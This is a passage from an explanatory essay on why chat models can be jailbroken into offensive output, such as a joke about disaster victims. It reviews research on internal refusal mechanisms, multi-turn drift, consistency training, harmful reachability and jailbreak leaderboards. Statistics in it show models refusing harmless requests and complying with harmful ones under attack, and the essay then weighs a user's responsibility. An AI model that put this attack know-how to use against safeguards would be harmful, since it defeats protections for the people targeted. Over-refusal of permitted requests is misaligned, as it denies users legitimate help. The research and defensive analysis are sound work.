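These labels describe only what happened in the ablation. In a second test, the researchers multiplied the activity of selected heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat by five. The jailbreak normally worked on 16 per cent of 520 harmful requests. It worked on 4 per cent with three safety heads amplified, and on 64 per cent with three continuation heads amplified. The researchers also built a method that favours safety heads over continuation heads as the model writes. On a separate set of 100 requests, it cut the jailbreak's success rate from 58 to 10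 per cent in LLaMA and from 68 to 7 per cent in Qwen. Treating randomly chosen heads the same way made almost no difference.

The safety heads had different functions in the two models. When Deng and colleagues asked LLaMA to judge whether requests were harmful, silencing its safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89 to about 52 per cent. Silencing Qwen's safety heads had no effect on recognition, and the researchers think those heads mainly carry out the refusal.

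This is fairly strong evidence that continuing and refusing compete inside these two models. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general, since the models are small by current standards and the researchers have not tested role-play or long conversations. They also cut off each reply after 32 tokens, so their results mostly concern how replies begin.

### Drift over a long conversation

Users can sometimes get past a refusal by escalating gradually. A conversation might begin with a gentle comedy about a fictional village and end with jokes that the model would have refused to write at the start, although no single message asked for much more than the one before.

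*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models against a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful aim after a refusal. All the models became more likely to comply as the conversation went on, while an automatic filter rated more and more of the user's messages as safe. The study explains this by the model's own earlier replies, which help carry the conversation forward. Once a model has written several mild jokes about Blorps, another joke is the natural continuation, and the user can ask for it in a few innocent words.

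Drift also happens in harmless conversations. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model had to keep to a word limit while later messages asked for changes of style. It exceeded the limit on the second and third turns, then met it again after being reminded of the original rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 kept to the limit throughout. Drift may therefore be partly a general weakness in following early instructions, including safety rules.

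It's less clear what changes inside the model. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three open-weight models and found that the models' internal activity distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones more clearly as the conversations went on. But the activity that indicated harm was only weakly related to the activity that indicated whether an attack would succeed. This resembles the role-play result, although Husieva and Alvarez only measured the activity and didn't change it, so they can't say what caused the models to comply. They also describe earlier work on one Llama model that examined the model's replies instead of the user's messages. As those conversations went on, the activity for the replies became more like the activity for harmless text.

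Lu and colleagues found that in long conversations, how far a model had moved from its assistant character depended mainly on the user's latest message, and much less on how far it had moved before. Conversations about coding kept the model close to the assistant character, while emotional conversations and philosophical ones about AI drew it away, even though the simulated users weren't attempting a jailbreak. A slow build-up is still possible, because the latest message depends on what came before, but the finding suggests that some apparent drift in the model is really a change in what the user is asking for.

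### Jailbreaks as a failure of invariance

Another approach compares the model's replies rather than its internal activity. Han and colleagues call jailbreaking a failure of invariance because the reply changes while the intent does not. They apply the same term to sycophancy, in which a model gives a wrong answer because the user has said they believe it. In both cases, adding irrelevant text to the prompt changes a reply that would otherwise have been right.

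Consistency training is meant to correct this by teaching a model to answer a disguised request as it would answer the plain one. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried two versions, training the model either to give the same reply to both prompts or to have similar internal activity for both. Both versions made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less sensitive to irrelevant text, but matching the replies worked better against jailbreaks.

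With this method, the model supplies its own training examples, so a company doesn't have to write new refusals or reuse those of an older, weaker model. The drawback of this version is that the examples are fixed before training begins, so the model may learn to recognise the particular jailbreaks in the set.

Han and colleagues changed this in May 2026. They start with two copies of a model and train only one. That copy sees the disguised prompt $\tilde{x}$ and writes a reply. The frozen copy sees the plain request $x$ and scores every token of the same reply. For each token $y_t$, training reduces the gap

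$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log p_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. If the trained copy starts to insult the Blorps, the gap is large, because the frozen copy would almost never write those words in response to a plain request for an insult. Training then makes them less likely. Since the trained copy writes fresh replies at every step, it gets corrected on the mistakes it currently makes.

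The researchers used 100 pairs of prompts for training and tested three open-weight models on 100 new requests. Both the new method and the older one cut the success rate of ready-made jailbreaks from between 32 and 38 per cent to 4 per cent or less. The new method also stopped almost all attacks by a program trained to attack each model, while that program still succeeded on about 12 and 4 per cent of requests against two models trained with the older method. The paper's abstract gives a higher average for the older method, 13 per cent. On the third model, gpt-oss-20b, the older method reduced accuracy on three tests of general ability to below 10 per cent. The new method preserved much more of the model's accuracy.

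Consistency training can only copy refusals the model already makes. If the model sometimes insults Blorps when asked plainly, the frozen copy will allow some insults, and training will carry them over to the disguised prompts. Someone also has to decide which added text is irrelevant, or the model will refuse people with good reasons for asking, such as the screenwriter working on a phishing scene.

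### What the explanations don't predict

These accounts explain why a change of wording can matter so much when the model's abilities and the user's aim stay the same. They also explain the repeated finding that a model can comply while its internal activity marks the request as harmful. They are much less useful for predicting whether a given prompt will work on a given model. Competing objectives would explain why role-play succeeds, for instance, but not why the same prompt would usually work on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which tries to refine the two explanations from 2023, acknowledges that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail against particular jailbreaks.

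Jailbreaks may not all work for the same reason. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, took individual successful jailbreaks and searched for the smallest set of internal changes that would make the model refuse. In a Llama model, about six changes were enough on average when chosen separately for each jailbreak, while earlier methods often failed even after 20. This supports their view that different jailbreaks work through different internal changes, which may also depend on the subject of the request. But the method starts from a jailbreak that has already succeeded, so a company can't use it to predict new ones.

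It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to offensive jokes. Most of the test requests concern crime and other wrongdoing, although one of Deng and colleagues' test sets includes a request for a sexist email about a colleague. A joke about Blorps may be affectionate or degrading depending on a few words and who will read it, whereas a request for help with a burglary is harmful in almost any wording. The internal signals that separate harmful requests from harmless ones may therefore be weaker for jokes, but none of these studies measured those signals for jokes separately.

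## Why safety tuning has not closed the route

Safety tuning makes offensive replies unlikely but not impossible, so a user who sends a prompt many times or rewords it may still get one. Filters and other safeguards reduce the risk further, and some companies now use them very effectively against requests about weapons and hacking. Companies seem to use these safeguards less against insults and hate speech, which are also harder to define.

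### Harmful reachability

A chat model gives some probability to every possible reply to a prompt. Harmful reachability is the total probability of all the replies that would break the rules:

$$H(x) = \sum_{y\ \text{harmful}} p(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a possible reply. A tester who sends the prompt once and gets a refusal learns that refusals are fairly likely, but not whether $H$ is one in five or one in a million.

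In October 2026, *Refusal Is Not Robustness* reported estimates of $H$ for four small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests on subjects such as harassment, fraud and malware. All four models refused every request when they always chose the most probable next token. But their estimated reachability varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for a Llama model and 0.004 for two Qwen models to 0.211 for a Mistral model.

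These estimates are rough because nobody can examine every possible reply. The researchers followed only the one or two most likely tokens at each step, stopped after eight tokens, and had another model judge whether each opening was harmful. This method misses harmful replies that begin in less likely ways, and the judging model can misclassify such a short opening. To check the estimates, the researchers sampled 100 replies from every model to each of 540 jailbreak prompts. Prompts with higher estimated reachability tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73.

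Even the lower figures are large enough to matter. Suppose that Ana's plain request for a joke about the disaster victims has a reachability of 0.004, and that each try is independent. The chance of getting at least one such joke in 100 tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.004)^{100} \approx 0.33$$

At 0.211, ten tries would succeed about 91 per cent of the time. The company also has to think about all its users together. If 10,000 people each sent the request once, about 40 of them would get the joke at the lower rate. (The published figures describe a whole set of requests, so the reachability of any single request could be much higher or lower.)

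Ana would need only patience to do all of this, not a jailbreak. A jailbreak raises $H$ itself. When the researchers tried 18 known jailbreaks on each request and kept the highest estimate, reachability rose to 0.144 for the Llama model and to between 0.78 and 0.91 for the other three.

### A theorem about prompts

More tuning could push these probabilities lower. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this is not enough, because some prompt will still bring the bad behaviour out. They treat a model, before it receives any prompt, as a mixture of two sources of text:

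$$P = \alpha P_- + (1 - \alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ is an ill-behaved source, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved source, which is tiny in a well-tuned model. Every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good). The proof relies on four assumptions:

1. The weight $\alpha$ is small but not zero.
2. The ill-behaved source stays ill-behaved whatever the prompt, so its average score never rises above some negative number $\gamma$.
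3. The two sources are easy enough to tell apart. On average, each new sentence from $P_-$ provides more than a fixed amount of evidence, $\beta$, that it came from $P_-$ and not from $P_+$.
4. The model stays frozen, so that only the prompt can change its behaviour.

Then for any small number $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is

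$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof works because a prompt changes the weights of the two sources, and the right prompt can give the ill-behaved source, $P_-$, almost all the weight however little it had at first. Because of the logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer adds very little to the length of that prompt. With $\beta = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences if $P_-$ starts with a weight of one in a billion, and about 3.1 if tuning makes that weight a thousand times smaller.

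These values are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's LLaMA models. They also tested the prediction on a chat version of Llama 2, whose behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, as the theory suggested. However, nobody can separate a real model into $P_-$ and $P_+$, so they used a copy trained to misbehave as a stand-in for $P_-$.

The second assumption is the most doubtful because it requires part of the model to stay abusive even when the prompt asks for something harmless, such as a cake recipe. The guarantee also depends on how abusive that part is. If $\gamma$ is only −0.1, the theorem guarantees only slightly rude output on average. The result is better treated as an explanation of why rarity alone gives weak protection than as proof that every chat model will write anything.

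The theorem also concerns the model's own output, but a commercial service usually puts filters around the model. Wolf and colleagues do consider one extra safeguard, in which the company generates $n$ replies and shows the best-behaved one. This lengthens the prompt an attacker needs by only $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences. But that system always shows the user one of the replies, whereas a filter can block them all.

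Suppose a jailbreak raises $H$ to 0.9 and a filter misses one harmful reply in 100. The user then sees a harmful reply with probability $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of seeing at least one is about 60 per cent, but most of those tries would trigger the filter, which gives the company a good reason to close the account. The theorem suggests that a company should not rely on tuning alone, but it does not rule out a service that is well protected in this way.

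### Why a fix may not carry over

A company that learns of a jailbreak can train its model to refuse it. But companies replace their models often, and a new model may be vulnerable to different prompts.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compares which jailbreak prompts 150 small models failed to refuse. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, the researchers took three models from separate pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting numbers and the order of its data. They then made two safety-tuned versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order. Each finished model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

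Models that shared a pretraining run had almost the same weaknesses, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same data, and only a little further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on chance events in its pretraining than on the data used. Replacing the safety data with other public safety data gave a similar result.

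They also looked at which of 91 jailbreak templates worked best on each model. After a second round of safety tuning on the same pretrained model, the best template stayed the best in 67 per cent of comparisons. After a new pretraining run, that fell to 27 per cent. A company that patches the worst jailbreaks on one model and then pretrains another should therefore expect the new model's worst jailbreaks to be different, even if it makes no deliberate changes.

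Jailbreaks still transfer between models. A correlation of 0.811 is high, and the prompts that most often worked on one model worked about 93 per cent as often on another model pretrained on the same data. A fix for a strong jailbreak is therefore probably worth keeping, though Chang and colleagues did not test fixes. Their models have at most a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not hold for commercial systems.

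The company also has more control over how often its model fails than over which prompts cause the failures. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about half of the variation in the overall failure rate, though that estimate has wide uncertainty. Chance differences between runs explain why old jailbreak lists go out of date, but the company is still responsible if its model fails constantly.

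### The cost of refusing too much

Over-refusal makes a model less useful, and it does not necessarily make the model safer.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. On one set of prompts, the share of harmless requests that a model refused ranged from 0.26 to 40.7 per cent. This share had almost no relation to how often the model complied with harmful requests (the correlation was −0.03). These four models show how differently the two errors can combine:

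| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata refused two in five harmless requests and still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both measures, so a model can be safe without refusing many harmless requests. But simply making an existing model more cautious can increase needless refusals, as Bianchi and colleagues found when they added too many safety examples.

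Refusals of harmless prompts affect some of the people a ban on hate speech should protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16 per cent of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When one user wrote of being proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B replied that it could not provide anything discriminatory. The models were often less careful about disability. Airavata gave harmful replies to 9 per cent of hateful prompts about mental disability, the highest rate that Al Hasan and Biswas found for any group. The figures for harmful replies are less certain than those for refusals, because the study's two automated judges often disagreed about what was harmful.

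Leading commercial models have the same problem. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 also blocked people who were only trying to measure what the model could do. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators using Anthropic's API got a refusal when a filter flagged their prompt. They then had to either score the task as a failure or send it to an older model.

When abusive requests are rare, a filter whose error rates sound low can still block far more innocent requests than abusive ones. For example, a filter might catch 90 per cent of requests for abuse and wrongly block 2 per cent of everything else. If one request in 1,000 asks for abuse, then out of a million requests the filter stops 900 abusive ones and 19,980 innocent ones, or about 22 innocent requests for every abusive one.

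### Abuse, quotation and satire

Offensive output is especially hard to filter because the same sentence can serve different purposes. If a model writes "Blorps are vermin", it could be an insult from a user who hates Blorps, a line on a museum label about anti-Blorp propaganda, or the words of a foolish politician in a satire. The words alone don't show which it is, and the rest of the text may not either.

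The harm in weapon-making instructions depends less on context than the harm in offensive output. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *AI Security Leaderboard* when they built a set of test requests about weapons and hacking. They wanted requests that were harmful whatever reason a user gave, so they asked experts whether each one could be made to sound innocent without changing its content. For example, asking how to get a gun to shoot a crowd fails this test, because without the stated purpose it is just a question about getting a gun.

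Most requests for offensive jokes would fail it too, since a novelist could have a good reason to make them. Weapons are not a perfectly clear category either, since the experts sometimes disagreed about chemicals and explosives with legitimate uses. But a company can list dangerous procedures and block them for nearly everyone, while blocking slurs would also block historians, moderators and many of the people the slurs target.

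Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, describes model replies that begin with a refusal and then supply what the user wanted anyway, for example by presenting methods of emotional abuse as things to recognise. In a small sample of confirmed jailbreaks, about a fifth began with language that sounded like a refusal, a defence or a lesson. A filter that treats such openings as a sign of safety would miss these replies, but ignoring the openings could lead it to block real lessons about abuse.

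### Where companies have put their effort

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published in December 2025, Davies described how long his team at the UK AI Security Institute took to break the safeguards of leading models. On one model, the team took about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the difference to companies' dedicated work on a small group of dangerous requests.

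His figures are for universal jailbreaks, which reliably produce harmful information over many interactions. He distinguishes these from getting a model to say something toxic once. Ana needs only one joke, so her task is probably easier than the one that took his team 10 minutes, though he did not give a time for offensive jokes. He also says that a new model can look very robust in a company's safety report, and people on Twitter then quickly post toxic output from it. The report and the posts can both be accurate if the report mainly covers biology.

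The companies' documents suggest similar priorities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the filters on Claude Fable 5 screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model's abilities and building advanced AI. Offensive speech is not on that list, although the model's training covers it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests on biology, violence and cybersecurity, with no separate test for hate speech. Its tests of requests that combine text and images do include hate. Astra scored slightly lower there than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference was not statistically significant.

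Investment seems to work where companies make it. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test prompts were designed to beat earlier models, so Sol looks worse than it would in normal use. But half of the fixed set's prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training, so memorisation alone is unlikely to explain Astra's result. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

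Waiting for more capable models would probably achieve much less than targeted work such as separate filters and extra training. In a competition the Institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break, and capability explained about a tenth of the variation between models. The larger gains that Davies describes came from targeted work. His team needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

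Companies reasonably worry more about weapons than about jokes, because a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. Good results on weapons are therefore poor evidence of how well a model resists requests for abuse.

### Models that withstood the attacks

Davies said in that talk that his team had broken every model it tried. Results from July 2026 are more encouraging. FAR.AI tried 1,500 jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. A program assembled 1,000 of these at random from known parts, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

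Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models did much worse:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
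| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The $14,000 figure, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a statistical lower limit, since an attacker might spend that much and still find nothing. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

Two companies had stopped attacks that worked hundreds of times on their competitors' models, which is strong evidence that jailbreaks are not inevitable. FAR.AI also says that every weakness it found belongs to a known type with an existing defence, and that other companies already use those defences. The tests found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either, so the result was not a fluke of one release.

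GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 jailbreaks when the researchers tested the models as companies provide them to customers, with any filters in place. This result is not evidence that tuning alone is enough. The model refused only 59 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in its products. The two sets of prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the filters account for much of the model's resistance.

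FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to a particular model's replies, which take more resources and are often more effective. It didn't test offensive speech either. The researchers chose weapons and hacking partly because companies have worked hardest on safeguards there, and they think a model with weak protection in those areas is probably weak elsewhere too. But strong protection in those areas doesn't imply strong protection elsewhere, so Fable 5's success with weapons is little help in predicting whether it would write Ana's joke.

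### Hate, insults and sexual content

Franco's study, from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, does include offensive speech. It used automated attacks to test three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Five judge models from different companies reviewed each apparent success, which counted as a jailbreak only if at least four agreed that the reply was harmful.

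The percentages below cover the two kinds of attack that Franco ran in full against all three models. One rewrites a prompt in response to the model's earlier replies, and the other tries once to persuade the model.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, hate speech and discrimination | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Sexual content, gore and cultural offence | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
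| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| All ten categories | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

The two Fable models were much better protected against hacking requests than against requests for abuse. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded about 15 times as often for insults, hate speech and discrimination as for cybersecurity. This pattern fits with Anthropic's decision to give the Fable models special filters for cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to hacking requests than to requests for abuse, so offensive speech is not always the easiest output to obtain.

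Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models, but it was the easiest to break. Attacks seeking insulting or harassing speech succeeded against it 27.4 per cent of the time. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may account for part of the difference. However, that would not easily explain why Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 4.8 on child safety.

Fable 5 also answered less often, replying to 56 per cent of the attacking prompts, compared with 76 per cent for Fable 5.1 and 91 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the attacks that rewrote their prompts succeeded about 10 per cent of the time against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 12 per cent against Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage against these attacks therefore came from giving no answer. This still protects people from abusive output, but it may also leave innocent requests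 unanswered.

Fable 5 produced 620 confirmed harmful replies across all of Franco's tests, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. These results are compatible because FAR.AI was looking for one jailbreak that would work on most requests in an area, while Franco counted every individual success and let some attacks adapt. Franco's measure is more relevant to offensive output, because a user needs only one vile reply to have a screenshot to share.

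Earlier models also produced offensive speech when attacked. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI for the technology company Cisco. Single-prompt attacks succeeded most often for hate speech, at 27.5 per cent, followed by profanity, at 26.5 per cent. Cisco chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have, so ordinary users would not see these rates. The prompts may also have been harder for some subjects than for others.

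### How much effort it takes

Cisco also let its attackers continue for several turns, changing their approach as they went. This made some models look very different:

| Model | Success with one prompt | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
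| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Testing GPT-5.4 with single prompts would have found about one failure in 36 attempts, but a persistent user might have succeeded about one time in four. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of longer attacks against Grok 4.1 Fast, but users of an app built on the model may not know whether its developer has turned it on.

Longer attacks on Amazon's models, however, succeeded less often than single prompts. One possible reason, based on the theory from Wolf and colleagues, is that a refusal becomes part of the conversation the model continues, so an early refusal can make later ones more likely. But Conley and Chang used different sets of prompts in the two tests, which may explain part of the difference.

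Someone with an automated attacker may need only a few tries to jailbreak a model. When Franco's attacking program could revise its prompts up to three times, about half of its successes against the two Fable models came in the first round. Well-known disguises that never change worked in fewer than 0.2 per cent of about 47,000 attempts against each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so someone who copies an old jailbreak from a forum will usually fail against these models.

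Ana's chances of success depend on which model she uses, how well its company protects against insults in particular, and how long she keeps trying. Without those details, it means little to claim that a model "can be jailbroken" or that it is robust, especially if the company claiming robustness has only tested requests about weapons.

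## What the person who elicits the output answers for

Suppose the model has written the joke about the disaster victims, and Ana hasn't sent it to anyone. The joke exists only because of her prompts, but its wording came from the model. Her responsibility depends on whether the joke counts as her doing and whether it can be wrong to obtain something that nobody else has seen.

### The tool argument

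One view is that a chat model is a tool, and that a person who deliberately uses a tool is responsible for the result. Applied to Ana, the argument has three premises:

1. The model has no intentions, so it can't be to blame for the joke.
2. Ana wanted a degrading joke and deliberately got past the model's refusal to obtain one.
3. When someone deliberately uses a thing that can't be to blame, the result is that person's doing.

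It follows that the joke is Ana's doing. Some people go further and conclude that the company has no share in it.

Mike Solana, of the investment firm Founders Fund, seems to have taken this further step in an argument with Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, in early 2023. Marcus had published an essay warning that the new chat version of Microsoft's Bing search engine could write misinformation backed by fake references. His evidence came from Shawn Oakley, whom he called a jailbreaking expert. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Solana answered with sarcastic tweets comparing Bing to a text editor. The newsletter takes him to mean that people who consciously break a product's filters should blame their own misuse, not the product.

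Solana was right that Oakley was responsible for the misinformation he elicited. But Marcus was making a claim about Bing, and Oakley reported that standard techniques were enough to elicit the misinformation, which suggests that Bing's safeguards were easy to get around.

None of the three premises mentions the company, so they can't show that it is blameless. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, argue that users, developers, institutions and society share responsibility for output, and that sharing it does not dilute it. On this view, Ana can be fully responsible for what she did, whatever the company's share is.

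The first premise is safer than it looks, because it requires only that nobody can sensibly punish a chat model or demand an apology from it, not a theory of what goes on inside one. The second premise is sometimes false, because some models comply with a plain request. But the conclusion doesn't really depend on the refusal, since the user asked for the joke either way. The refusal matters more as evidence of intent, because a person who rewords a request five times after being turned down can hardly have made it by accident.

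### Testing the comparison with a text editor

The third premise is easiest to accept for tools that add nothing of their own. If Ana typed the joke in a text editor, she would have to think of it herself, whereas a chat model supplies the wording and perhaps the whole idea. The Algorithmic Bridge similarly objects to Solana that Bing can produce persuasive misinformation in bulk and Microsoft Word can't. Bulk matters more for propaganda than for a single joke, though Ana could also ask for 200 jokes and keep the cruellest.

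The newsletter also objects that chat models come without a manual. Carmakers explain what a car is for and how it can fail, and drivers take lessons. Companies released chat models partly to find out what would happen, and users can't reliably predict what a given prompt will produce. This is a good excuse for someone whose innocent question gets a vile answer, but a weak one for Ana, who learned from the refusal that the company didn't want its model used this way. Companies also give more warning than they did in 2023. OpenAI, for example, tells users in its *Terms of Use* (2026) that output may be offensive and lists prohibited uses.

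Prompting a chat model is more like commissioning a writer than using a text editor. If Ana paid a comedy writer for the joke, she would be responsible for ordering it and the writer for agreeing to write it. With a chat model, nobody has the writer's role, because nobody at the company read her request and decided to fulfil it. But Ana's part is the same in both cases, since she wanted the joke, described it and kept asking until she had it.

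### Words that Ana didn't choose

Ana could reply that she neither wrote the joke nor knew what it would say. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an event only if the person had some control over it and some ability to foresee it. A responsibility gap occurs when people would normally look for someone to hold responsible, but nobody meets these conditions.

In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr recounts an early example by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. A lift in an office tower learns from the building's traffic how to reduce waiting times. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, so nobody there could have predicted or prevented the delay.

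Nobody in that story was trying to strand the executive, but Ana was trying to get a degrading joke. She couldn't predict the exact words, but she chose her prompt because it made that kind of text likely. Not knowing the words doesn't excuse her, just as someone who sets fire to a house isn't excused by not knowing which room will burn first.

Criminal law has a similar rule for people who act through an innocent agent, such as a young child or an adult they have deceived. It treats them as having committed the crime themselves. In *R v Michael*, an English case from 1840, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave his nurse a bottle of poison and called it medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and put it aside, but the nurse's five-year-old son gave the baby some, and the baby died. The court convicted the mother of murder, although the death didn't happen as she had planned.

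The comparison with Ana is only partial. An innocent agent is a human being who would be guilty if not for their age or ignorance. A chat model isn't a person in law, so a court can treat it as an instrument, like a gun or a forged letter, without needing the innocent-agent rule. The rule also requires a crime, and writing a cruel joke in private usually isn't one. But Ana's case illustrates why a person can answer for the result they set out to get even when someone or something else determines the details.

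Responsibility is harder to judge when the output goes beyond what the person eliciting it wanted. Suppose the joke falsely accuses a real survivor, by name, of causing the disaster, though Ana didn't ask for that. Ana was arguably careless, since chat models are known for inventing facts, but the accusation has done no damage while only she has read it. Once she has read it, she can't claim to be unaware of it if she passes the joke on.

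### Who is speaking?

Löhr thinks chatbots create a further gap, which concerns speech acts. These are things people do by speaking, such as stating a fact, making a promise or giving an order, and they create obligations to particular people. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, the friend owes you, not the public at large, a good reason for saying so. When a chatbot breaks a promise, the user wants to hold someone to it, but the chatbot can't bear the obligation and no human made the promise. Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

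Some philosophers fill the gap with a proxy account, in which a person or firm speaks through the machine. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, for example, hold that a chatbot speaks on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Löhr rejects this for advanced chatbots. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning about its owner after the sale. If it wrongly says the sun is shining, he argues, Amazon doesn't owe the owner an apology, because the product is working as sold and still has to learn. This reasoning is less convincing for a model that doesn't change between conversations. Löhr also accepts that a company is responsible for racist or sexist output, so the gap he describes mostly concerns everyday mistakes and broken promises.

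His examples involve users who want the assistant to be right. A deliberate jailbreak, by contrast, seems to close most of the gap. Ana can't complain that the model wronged her, since she got what she wanted. If anyone is speaking through the model, it is more plausibly Ana than the engineers, because she chose the subject and the target, while they had trained the model to decline.

The remaining question is what Ana owes the people the joke degrades. The bereaved families could demand an apology from anyone who insults them. Ana is responsible for the joke's existence, but she has not yet insulted them, because nobody has told the joke to anyone.

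A user can also enter a harmless prompt and get abuse. In *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, a study of AI images of recognisable people, Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) argue that responsibility depends on the prompt. A user who maliciously seeks a harmful image shares responsibility for it. But if the single word "person" produced a defamatory picture of someone famous, those who built the system would be responsible for remedying it.

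### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that credit and blame have different requirements. A person deserves credit for a good result only if they put in effort, showed talent or sacrificed something, but they can deserve blame for a bad result merely by being reckless or negligent. For example, a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT deserves little praise if it is good, but can still be at fault if it contains invented facts that mislead someone. On this view, it is consistent to treat Ana as the author of the model's vile joke, even though few people would call her a great comedian if it had written a kind and brilliant one.

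This removes the suspicion of unfairness, but it doesn't prove that Ana is already to blame. Porsdam Mann and colleagues discuss people who use generated text in ways that affect others, and Ana hasn't used the joke for anything. At this stage, the case against her has to rest on what she deliberately tried to get.

Jailbreaking also differs from their examples in that it can take skill. Alex Albert, the student who ran Jailbreak Chat, told Metz that getting an answer out of a reluctant model was like unlocking the next level of a video game. If that skill deserves credit, the credit is for the prompt, not the joke. The effort can also count against the elicitor, because someone who works on a prompt all evening has shown more determination to get the abuse than someone who pastes in a stranger's prompt out of boredom.

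OpenAI's contract provides that, as between the company and the user, the user owns the output and is responsible for it. That ownership may be worth little because, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues note, a work with too little human input may legally have no author.

### What the elicitor wanted it for

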